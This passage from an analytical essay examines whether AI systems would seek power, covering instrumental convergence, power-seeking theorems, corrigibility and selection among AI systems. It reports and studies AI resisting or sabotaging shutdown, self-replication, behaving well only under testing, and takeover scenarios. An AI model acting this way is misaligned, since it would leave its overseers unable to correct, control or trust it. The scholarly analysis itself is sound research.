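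*Is Testosterone Linked to Human Aggression?* (Geniole et al., 2020) pooled the research and found only weak correlations between people's testosterone levels and their aggression.

| What the studies measured | Correlation with aggression |
| --- | --- |
| Usual testosterone level, both sexes | 0.05 |
| Usual testosterone level, men only | 0.07 |
| Short-term change in testosterone | 0.11 |
| Testosterone given by experimenters | 0.05, not clearly different from zero |

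A correlation of 0.07 means that testosterone accounts for about 0.5% of the variation in aggression between men. The evidence linking testosterone to dominance-seeking, which is distinct from aggression, is no stronger. Dekkers and colleagues (2019) pooled 33 studies of the theory that testosterone promotes dominance and other status-seeking when the stress hormone cortisol is low. They found a very small effect and only marginal support for the theory. Winning a contest also tends to raise testosterone slightly compared with losing, so causation can run the other way.

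Even when testosterone affects status-seeking, it does not necessarily make people domineering. Eisenegger and colleagues (2010) gave women either testosterone or a placebo before they bargained over money. The women given testosterone made fairer offers, perhaps because having an offer rejected would have been humiliating. Women who believed they had received testosterone made less fair offers, whichever they had taken.

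These results do not completely refute LeCun and Zador. Small differences between adults are weak evidence of what the hormone does before birth or why males fight more than females. Castration also calms males of many species. The claim may be roughly right about male and female elephants but still poorly explain which people seek power.

Powerful people are not generally less intelligent than others, either. *Intelligence and Leadership* (Judge, Colbert and Ilies, 2004) combined 151 samples and estimated a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership. *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used tests that Swedish men took for military service and reported that the typical head of a large company had scored in the top 17%. That is well above average but far from the very top. Powerful people are therefore "rarely the smartest", but the same would be true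 of people in almost any large occupation, because the very smartest people are few.

Leading a company is a poor measure of dominance because groups often choose leaders for their skill, and because it shows who gets power rather than who wants it. The closest evidence on the desire for power comes from O'Boyle and colleagues (2013), who combined 48 samples and found essentially no relation between intelligence and psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. Together these findings support Pinker's distinction, since intelligence seems to help people gain rank but does not make them more callous or manipulative.

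Another objection to Pinker's remark about female lines is that women, though they commit far fewer killings than men, have seldom commanded armies. Dube and Harish (2020), in *Queens*, compared European rulers from the fifteenth to the twentieth century and found that states under queens were more likely to be at war than states under kings. Married queens were more likely than married kings to be the attackers. Unmarried queens were more often attacked, so some of the wars reflect their enemies' choices. A powerful position can lead a person to use force even if she has little taste for it, and an AI system could hold such a position too.

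### Why the conclusion does not follow

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if nothing except natural selection can produce a drive to dominate. Birds can fly because selection shaped their wings, but aeroplanes fly without having evolved. Natural selection also produced human intelligence, so the same reasoning would imply that machines cannot be intelligent, which neither Pinker nor LeCun believes.

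The best reply from defenders of this view is that engineers deliberately give machines intelligence and have no reason to give them a wish to dominate. This is reasonable if someone would have to install the drive on purpose. It is weaker for language models, whose aims come from training, because it does not rule out training producing the drive by accident.

An AI system might also intend to dominate people without having a drive to do so. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with the ending of *AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander helped to write, and presents it as an example of doom-mongering. In that ending, an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. The system does not crave rank. It fills the land with factories and solar panels and then kills the remaining humans because they are in its way. The story may be far-fetched for other reasons, but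 it does not depend on machines having an alpha-male psychology. Clark, in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley*, similarly notes that the argument for power-seeking as a means requires that a system competently pursue a goal, not that it desire domination.

The argument from evolution gives a good reason not to expect machines to want rank simply because they are intelligent, but it rules out only one known source of the intent to dominate. People who still expect that intent in machines propose three others: the usefulness of power for almost any goal, competition between AI systems, and the human writing that language models learn from.

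## The view that any capable pursuer of goals has reason to seek power

An agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power helps achieve many other goals. A charity director who wants to end malaria needs money, staff and a secure position, and so does a fraudster. Some theorists expect capable machines to reason the same way. On this view, an intent to dominate requires only a goal, enough understanding of the world to see what would help, and the ability to act.

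### Means that serve almost any goal

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. Without special precautions, he wrote, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things because it can't play chess while turned off and would play better with more computing power. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that appears unless designers counteract it, not an instinct.

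The philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the idea into two theses in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A machine far more intelligent than people might want only to make paperclips. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates this thesis to David Hume's view that reason serves the passions and cannot produce them. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with different final goals may share some of the means to them. Bostrom listed five: surviving, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

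Pinker and Bostrom both hold that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals. Pinker finds this reassuring, since an intelligent machine need not aim to rule. Bostrom concludes that its goals need not be decent either, and that power will probably help it achieve them, whatever they are.

Survival is the easiest item on Bostrom's list to defend, because an agent that still exists can usually either act or do nothing, while a destroyed agent can only do nothing. Removing rivals is a more alarming addition. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligent machine would want to stop people from building another one, because it might have to share the universe's resources with the rival. Since people might build the rival soon, the machine might act before it was ready.

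Keeping one's goals is the most disputed item. A person who wants to build a hospital has a reason to refuse a pill that would make him want to build a casino, because taking it would make the hospital less likely. But *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that dropping a goal is not irrational, because the agent then no longer has a goal that it is failing to serve. This seems right about someone who simply changes his mind, but less convincing about an agent that judges every choice by its present goal, since it will count a future change of goal as a loss.

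Even that agent might sometimes gain from changing its goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) presents cases in which this depends on the agent's surroundings. For instance, if others can inspect its goals, an agent that truly comes to value keeping promises may get better deals.

### The robot that fetches coffee

The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarized the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019): "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." He used the same example that year against LeCun and Zador's claim that machines would lack a survival instinct because they did not evolve. The debate took place in a public Facebook thread, where Yoshua Bengio, another AI researcher, asked LeCun to answer Russell.

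To put numbers on Russell's example, suppose a robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is a 1% chance that a person will switch it off on the way. The robot also has a button that disables the person. Its expected score is 0.99 if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. A robot that maximises its expected score will press the button, even without hatred, fear or a desire for power.

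LeCun replied that the robot's reason to survive disappears once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He also argued that engineers could add new safeguards when they saw bad behaviour, much as societies add laws, or build a second machine to stop the first. Zador sided with LeCun.

A safeguard can change the robot's choice. If the score falls by 0.5 whenever the robot disables a person, pressing the button is worth only 0.5 and the robot will leave it alone. But it might still lock the door or hide the switch, because the penalty covers neither. Russell worries that people cannot list every harmful shortcut in advance, and that a more capable machine will find more of them. The machine may also have a reason to resist safeguards added later. Both sides accept that a badly chosen goal could make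 a machine dangerous without an instinct for survival, but they disagree about how hard it is to choose a good one.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave the general reply to the evolutionary objection in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Evolution may explain why many humans want power for its own sake, but the argument from usefulness does not depend on machines wanting it that way. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that make and carry out plans, understand how having power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, business or hacking. A program that only recognises tumours in X-rays is not such a system, because it does not make plans or understand power, though it may outperform the best humans at that task.

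### Counting the outcomes

Some researchers have tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. A small example shows how the proofs work. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to outcome A, or right, which lets it choose later between B, C and D. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so let its values for the four outcomes be random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the one it values most. Three of the four are on the right, so the agent will go right with a probability of 3/4.

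This does not depend on how far apart the values are. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 7, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of those put the largest on the right. If A is "the agent is off", then agents with most sets of values will avoid it, because there is one way to be off and several ways to be on.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They model the world as a Markov decision process, which is a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that take the agent from one state to another. The agent always chooses the actions that yield the highest total reward, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by γ^*t*, where γ is a number below 1.

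They define the power of a state *s* as follows:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward of the present state, and V*(*s*, γ) is the highest total reward the agent could obtain from there. The average is over the rewards the agent might care about. Turner and colleagues subtract R(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect the state it is in, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the agent's average ability to get what it wants, across the different things it might want.

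Suppose everything an agent could do from state A has a counterpart among the things it could do from state B, once the labels of some states are swapped. They prove that B then has more power than A under at least as many reshufflings of the rewards as A has more power than B. They also prove that if an agent must choose between two regions that it can reach only through that choice, and one contains a relabelled copy of the other, entering the larger region is optimal under at least as many reshufflings as entering the smaller one.

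In one example from Turner and colleagues, an agent can enter a room on the right, enter a slightly more restricted room on the left, or shut down for good. More reshufflings of the rewards favour the right-hand room than the left, and either room does better than shutting down. They extend these results to infer that agents which maximise their average reward over the long run will tend to avoid shutdown. They also suggest, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

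The proofs concern agents that always find the best course of action, which no trained system does. They also establish little about how much value an agent would give up for more options. In the fork example, going right carries no penalty. Suppose instead that the four values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that going right carries a penalty of 0.25. The chance that the agent goes right falls from 75% to about 50%. With a penalty of 0.5, it falls to about 27%.

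### What random goals predict

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow objects to Bostrom that even if power would be useful to a machine, it may not be rational for the machine to seek it. Gallow grants that being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he isn't going to try to become one, because the effort would outweigh the value of the money to him and he might fail. Similarly, if a machine's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would only delay the milk.

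A common answer is that gaining power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligent machine. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the drawbacks are small is already assuming something about the machine's desires. That is true of some drawbacks, such as having to interrupt work the machine would rather continue. But others, such as the time required and the risk of failure, depend partly on ability, and a more capable agent could reduce them whatever it wanted.

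Gallow then asks what we could predict about a perfectly rational agent with random desires. He assumes that we don't expect it to prefer any possible world to any other, that its desires are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and that how much it wants one world is independent of how much it wants another. In a single decision between two actions, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, so the chance that it prefers seizing power to not seizing it is one half.

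The fork shows how this and the result from Turner and colleagues can both be right. If A, B, C and D are four complete plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but three of the four begin by going right. Gallow himself finds that random agents lean towards actions that leave them more choices later, and towards keeping their present desires.

He also finds that random agents somewhat favour actions that leave less to chance, which can work against gathering power. An action with one certain result may be very good or very bad by the agent's standards, while the value of an action with many possible results is an average, so it is usually less extreme. A predictable action is therefore more likely to be the best one available. In an example with three actions, the chances of being best are about 38%, 33% and 29%, from the most predictable to the least. Surviving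 or becoming more intelligent may make the future less predictable, so this tendency could favour the opposite of what Bostrom expects.

Nobody knows how these tendencies would balance in a real decision. People also don't build machines by choosing goals at random, and Gallow says it is fair to expect a machine trained for a task to be more likely to want to do that task. His analysis is strong evidence against the claim that we can predict catastrophe just from knowing that a machine is intelligent, without knowing its goals, but it is weak evidence about any particular machine, because the people who train a machine know something about what it will want.

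In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about, whether for certain or with some probability. If one position offers everything a second offers and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first also widens that range in every direction, as extra money or computing time might roughly do, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

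Real positions are rarely so easy to compare. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that wants to avoid only one outcome will prefer the first position, where it can avoid that outcome with certainty instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome will prefer the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Nobody can say which position is more powerful, in a sense that would predict the agent's choice, without knowing something about what the agent wants.

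Tarsney points out that this matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete power, because the ability to bring about nearly anything is attractive to an agent with nearly any values. It matters more in a world like ours, where seeking power is risky and even the most powerful people cannot come close to complete power. The case for instrumental convergence is therefore much stronger for a machine that could overpower everyone than for one of many machines that people and other machines can hold in check.

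### From useful to catastrophic

Even an agent that seeks power may not seek very much of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that writers on AI risk conflate claims that need separate evidence. He accepts that power would help many agents reach their goals, but distinguishes this from the claim that many agents are likely to pursue it. A much stronger claim is that many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

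He illustrates the gaps with money. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money, but few seek it in ways that greatly harm others, and almost nobody tries to rule the world, which most people would not enjoy anyway.

Thorstad criticizes an argument that Carlsmith set out as six claims about the period up to 2070. In 2021 Carlsmith gave each claim a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

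| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
| --- | --- |
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and pursue goals | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power over humans in ways that do great damage | 65% |
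| This grows until humanity has lost all its power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 5%, which Carlsmith later raised to more than 10%. The numbers are personal judgements, but they show that he did not think catastrophe follows automatically from power being useful.

Thorstad argues that the usefulness of power would lead a machine to cause catastrophe only if its goals were extremely wrong. A machine that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea has a flawed goal but is no threat. A dangerous machine would have to care far too little about humans losing power, or want something else so much that it outweighed that loss. Russell gives the example of a machine that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs.

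Thorstad agrees that training can produce faulty goals. One agent, rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another learned to collect keys but ignore the chests they opened. But these were simple programs. When Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

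That answer is good evidence that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but not of what a model would do as an agent under pressure to finish a task, since a system can describe the right thing to do and then do something else. Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that no known case of a faulty goal comes close to the scale that the catastrophic claim requires.

He also objects to using Turner's theorem as evidence of catastrophe. Suppose the single state "off" were replaced with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If ten such outcomes replaced A in the fork, the best outcome would lie on the left ten times in thirteen. The same counting that predicted resistance to shutdown would then predict that most agents will choose to count sheep. If that is right, engineers have an easy way to prevent resistance to shutdown.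 If it is absurd, because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is a bad way to predict what agents do.

A defender should accept that this is absurd. Shutdown is unattractive because most goals people give machines concern things outside the machine, and a machine that is shut down can do little about them, however many internal states it can be in. This preserves the argument for avoiding shutdown, but the argument now relies on what the goals are about rather than on counting alone.

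Thorstad also argues that counting reshuffled rewards does not show which goals are likely. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because he could commit many other crimes against her, most reshufflings of his values would make him a criminal, but that does not mean he came close to becoming one. His upbringing made some values far more likely than others. Training does the same for machines, so their likely goals depend on how well training works.

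These objections show that the general arguments do not establish that catastrophe is likely. But Thorstad sets a high bar when he asks for evidence that a wide range of agents will probably seek power to a catastrophic extent. Carlsmith's fourth claim is only that some of the unsafe systems will seek power, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be ample reason to worry. Someone who thinks the chance is small therefore needs a reason to trust the training, as well as a good objection to the theorem.

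### Whether a machine could plan that far

Heylighen thinks a machine could not reason this way because of the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding which of the endless facts and possible consequences in a situation are worth considering. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns has roughly 4 × 10^88 possible sequences, far too many for any computer to check. The real world is much less orderly. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to account for people, but also for rust, termites, lightning, software bugs and nesting birds, and for how its measures against one would affect the others.

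Living things have many partial values, such as pain, curiosity and loyalty, that direct their attention to what matters and limit one another. Heylighen argues that language models get similar guidance by learning from people which next steps are plausible. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible step. If engineers forced it to care only about paperclips, they would also remove the values that let it choose among possible steps, making it less intelligent.

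The same calculation would also rule out good chess. Computers beat every human player without examining 10^88 sequences, because they search a small number of promising moves and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Seeking power doesn't require a complete list of obstacles either, and conquerors have succeeded without one. A machine halfway through a job needs only to detect that somebody is about to turn it off and that it could stop them.

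General-purpose resources such as money may even make the frame problem easier. A traveller who cannot foresee what will go wrong takes extra cash because it helps with many different problems. An agent with a limited ability to predict the future has the same reason to collect such resources.

Heylighen's point about mixed values is stronger than his point about computation. An agent that cares about many things may reject a plan that serves one of them very well, just as Thorstad refuses to rob a bank. But this protects people only if the agent's values include enough concern for them and still guide the agent when it acts. Reinforcement learning can also change which steps a model treats as plausible.

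### Goals that end when somebody says so

The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that means-end reasoning could work in principle but denies that machines need to have the kind of goal it starts from. His essay *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)* (2026) begins with the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Boudry thinks we find this natural because evolved creatures have goals that stay with them in every situation. A chess program, which has no such goal, chooses moves that help it win but does nothing to stop someone from switching it off just before checkmate.

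He therefore proposes that engineers give machines conditional, time-limited goals. A machine would pursue its task only while it was running and would always be subject to new instructions. Engineers could also set its reward to zero if it resisted shutdown. In a reply to a reader of the Human Progress newsletter, he gave the example of an intelligent drone ordered to find a target and blow itself up. The drone could be very capable without having survival as a goal.

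The drone example supports a narrower conclusion than Boudry draws. The drone has a reason to survive until it reaches the target but not afterwards, as expected of an agent for which survival is only a means. The important question is how it responds when somebody cancels the mission, which depends on whether its goal is "destroy the target" or "destroy the target unless told to stop".

The chess program is also a weak comparison. It evaluates only moves on a board and cannot represent or protect its own power supply, so it doesn't resist shutdown. Omohundro's chess-playing robot could represent being unplugged and act to prevent it. An AI agent that can read its owner's messages and run commands on the computer that hosts it is more like the robot.

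Conditional goals could solve the problem if engineers knew how to specify them and make machines adopt them, but specifying them is harder than it looks. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares and colleagues studied agents with a shutdown button. An agent that expects more reward for continuing has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and one that expects more for shutting down has a reason to get them to press it. Engineers can try to balance the rewards so that the agent expects the same reward either way, but then it has no reason to keep the button working. Boudry's penalty leaves a similar gap, because a machine that loses everything if it resists shutdown may still hide a fault so that nobody decides to shut it down.

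Russell and his colleagues describe a more promising version in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their robot tries to do what its owner wants but is unsure what that is. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If the robot goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the owner decide, and he stops the plan whenever it would hurt him, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. It loses that reason if it becomes certain that it is right, or thinks its owner is bad at judging his own interests.

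Getting a language model to adopt any such goal through training is a separate problem. A model may not follow an instruction to accept shutdown, and in tests some models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite being told not to. Boudry may be right that such behaviour is role-play that changes with the wording of the task, rather than a lasting wish to survive. But the argument from usefulness doesn't depend on such a wish, because an agent could prevent a shutdown just to finish one task.

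Boudry also grants that a system able to take over the world against human resistance would need long-term plans and stable goals, and that it would then make sense to say the system cared about its goals. But he denies that such goals appear automatically once a machine is intelligent enough. This is a fair limit on the theory of instrumental convergence, which covers what an agent with lasting goals has reason to do but not whether training will produce one. Developers do have a reason to try to produce one, because some customers want machines that can run projects for weeks.

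### Domination and destruction without hatred

If a machine can have intentions, this theory describes how it could intend to dominate people without caring about rank. Suppose a machine's goal is to build as many telescopes as possible, and it still needs humans to mine the metal. If it threatens to cut off their electricity unless they keep digging, it is aiming to rule them by coercion, because its plan depends on their obedience. It would have no further reason to rule them if robots could do the mining more efficiently.

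Destruction could also be a means to the machine's goal. The machine might kill people to stop them from switching it off or building a competitor. If it could stop them more easily by locking them out of a control room, it would have no reason to kill them.

In other cases the deaths would be a side effect. A machine that covers farmland with solar panels may foresee that people will starve, but its plan would work just as well on an empty planet. It does not intend their deaths, by the test that separates the terror bomber from the strategic bomber. This would not make the people any safer, but they might have a better chance of persuading it to use a desert instead, if a desert worked equally well.

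An agent can seek power without taking it from anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the pizza without depriving the others of it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. A machine whose goals fit well with human ones might therefore gain a great deal of power without any intent to dominate, although people would then depend on its goals staying that way.

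How much power such a machine would seek depends largely on whether its goal can be completed. A machine whose goal is to make ten thousand paperclips could finish, while one whose goal is to make as many as possible would always have a use for more metal. Even the first machine might keep counting its paperclips and guarding the warehouse if it valued being slightly more certain that it had made ten thousand, and valued nothing else.

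## The view that competition between AI systems will select for it

An agent with a lasting, open-ended goal has reason to seek power, but something has to give it that goal. Some theorists think competition will do so even if no designer wants it to. Systems that gather resources and are hard to replace will become common if people copy them more often than other systems. Machines would then be evolving, which would defeat the argument that they lack a drive to dominate because they did not evolve.

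### What natural selection requires

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin listed what a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, set out his three conditions, which mention neither genes nor DNA:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
2. Differential fitness: individuals with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates.
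3. Heredity: offspring tend to resemble their parents in the traits that affect success.

If a storm kills half the birds on an island at random, the population shrinks but does not evolve by selection, because no trait helped the survivors.

An equation by the geneticist George Price shows how fast a trait will spread. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, uses it in a form that comes to this:

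change in the average of *z* = Cov(*f*/*F*, *z*) + average change in *z* from parent to offspring

Here *z* is any measurable trait, *f* is the number of offspring an individual leaves, and *F* is the average of *f* across the population. The covariance, Cov, is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The last term counts each parent once for every offspring.

Suppose half of all AI systems resist replacement. Each year, every ten resistant systems become eleven and every ten of the others become nine. The covariance, which is the first term, is 0.05, so the resistant share rises from 50% to 55% in the first year and would reach about 88% after ten years. But if engineers removed the resistance from one in every eleven resistant systems each year, the last term would cancel the first and the share would stay at 50%. Much of the dispute is about which term will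 be larger.

### Why selection might favour selfish systems

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI development will meet all three conditions. He expects many AI systems rather than a single dominant one, and they will vary because companies, armies and private customers want them for different work. New systems will resemble old ones because developers reuse code, training data and designs, or imitate a competitor. The systems that people find accurate and efficient will spread, and the others will disappear.

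He then argues that the most influential systems will be selfish, meaning they will behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. A male lion often kills a rival's cubs, which makes their mother ready to mate again sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would soon become rare, though no lion is trying to spread its genes.

Several selfish traits might spread among AI systems. A company is more likely to keep a system that runs its payroll and its customers' accounts than one it can turn off without disruption. An agent that must never break the law has fewer options than one that must only avoid getting caught, so it will sometimes earn less. A system that only seems useful may spread as well as one that is useful, if its owner can't tell the difference. These traits could spread without anyone wanting a selfish machine, and one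 careful developer can't solve the problem alone, because less careful developers may win the customers.

Hendrycks compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, with later systems as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but they can't easily work out why a modern neural network does what it does. This loss of transparency is weak evidence of selection for selfishness, because developers adopted neural networks for their better performance and a system can be docile even if it is hard to understand.

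The argument is also stronger about behaviour than about intent. Hendrycks gives web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Google's Chrome displaced Internet Explorer because users preferred it, not because Chrome had any intent to win. A payroll system can likewise be hard to remove without any intent to stay in use. Selection would produce an intent to dominate only if systems with that aim spread better than systems that were just hard to replace. This is more plausible for agents that can plan, because an agent with an aim can find new ways to stay in use when circumstances change.

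### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they think the conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who holds that a population can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, new traits come from small random mutations, offspring inherit only from their parents, and nobody decides who reproduces. In AI development, by contrast, engineers make large, deliberate changes, companies borrow ideas from competitors, and people choose which systems to train and release.

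The most important difference is who does the selecting. Dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet Lewontin's conditions. But people usually kill a dog that attacks humans, or at least stop it from breeding, and most breeds have become meek and obedient as a result. Some breeds are fierce because their breeders wanted fierce dogs. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of using two meanings of "natural selection". They say he uses a broad one, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, and then infers selfishness from what happens when nobody directs the selection.

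Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still fully domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They warn that a domesticated system can still be dangerous, because an army might breed one to kill. They also accept a conditional version of Hendrycks's argument, that AI systems could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off if they escaped human control, copied themselves and competed for computing time and money over many generations.

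Boudry and Friederich dispute the argument that market competition takes the choice out of human hands because a company that breeds AI systems too cautiously loses its customers. They point to aviation and nuclear power, which became safer despite competition. Passengers want safe flights, regulators set standards, and an airline with a poor safety record may go bankrupt. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry 2025), a shorter account for general readers, makes a similar argument about competition between countries, that even hostile governments have no use for weapons that attack their makers.

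The examples show that competition need not make a technology more dangerous, but they may not apply to AI. A plane crash is hard to hide and harms the airline's own customers, whereas an AI system's disposition to cheat may stay hidden for years and harm people who never bought the system. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has far more uses, and that engineers understand it less well. They reply that people bred animals successfully for thousands of years without knowing anything about genes.

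But breeders can select only against what they notice. In Wrangham's account of human self-domestication, executions removed hot-tempered men and left those who could wait and plan. Developers who discard every model that behaves badly in testing may similarly keep some that behave badly only outside testing. Boudry and Friederich object that a system would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. This is a good reply to the idea that a system plots to survive its tests, but it doesn't apply to a system that happens to behave well only in situations resembling a test, which would pass without any planning.

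### The exchange over evolvable AI

In 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels brought the debate to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with *Evolvable AI*. The paper warns that evolvable AI, meaning systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, may soon emerge. It distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* equates these with domestication and going feral, respectively. The two sides therefore largely agree on what would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is.

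Müller and colleagues fear that imperfect control of AI reproduction could make things worse. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports their argument that such control would favour systems that can escape it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want human control over reproduction to be "absolute and complete".

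For example, suppose a thousand rogue copies of a program double in number every day, and a daily sweep deletes 60% of them. The copies shrink by a fifth each day and will soon be gone. But if one of the thousand has a variation that lets 60% of its descendants escape the sweep, its line grows by a fifth each day. After 30 days, about one ordinary copy is left, along with some 237 copies that are harder to catch. An imperfect sweep could have eliminated them all, but it would have had to delete more than half of every variant, including variants that nobody had seen yet.

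Boudry's published response, *Domesticated, Not Feral*, accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but called their view of how near it is "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) gave several reasons not to wait. They argued that even careful breeding can go wrong, because testers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Making a system more useful may also make it harder to control. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit prompt, or broke into other computers to do so. They conceded that evolution did not produce this ability, but said it could allow a transition to an ecosystem scenario.

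Copying alone would not complete that transition. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses spread without mutating, so they multiply but hardly evolve. To evolve, rogue AI copies would also need inherited differences that affected how well they spread. An agent that can rewrite its own instructions could produce these differences much faster than random errors would, which is a reason to take the warning seriously before anyone has seen such evolution.

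Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of certainty is no excuse for delay when the damage could be irreversible. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that excessive caution also does harm, and blames it for deaths from the fossil fuels that people burned instead of using nuclear power. He still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, so the two sides disagree less about what to do than the tone of their exchange suggests.

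A deeper disagreement is about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry answers that deception in biology benefits the deceiver's genes, whereas a language model in use gains nothing by fooling anyone, because its future copies don't depend on whether it succeeds. He thinks models only appear to deceive, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to feel it.

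A model need not have evolved interests, but deceptive behaviour can still affect which systems survive. Hendrycks notes that human raters reward the answers they believe are true, so training can favour telling people what they want to hear. If customers stay with the model that flatters them, its developer has a reason to build the next one the same way. The behaviour spreads in both cases, but neither shows that the model is deceiving anyone for its own sake.

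Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until it can be measured. They propose checking the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities, for the conditions that evolution requires.

### Systems that design their successors

Boudry and Friederich doubt that a self-improving AI would evolve blindly even if it escaped human control, since it could plan its own successors. Harris, a neuroscientist, has modelled a halfway case in which AI systems design their descendants but humans decide how much computing power each line gets. He represents the possible programs as an endlessly branching tree, because he assumes that evolution never returns to an earlier program. The number of copies of program *n* in the next generation is

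*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*)

Here *y*ₘ(*t*) is the number of copies of program *m* at time *t*, and its fitness, *f*ₘ, is the computing power that humans give to its descendants. Humans control *f*ₘ but not *Q*ₙₘ, the probability that *m* designs *n*.

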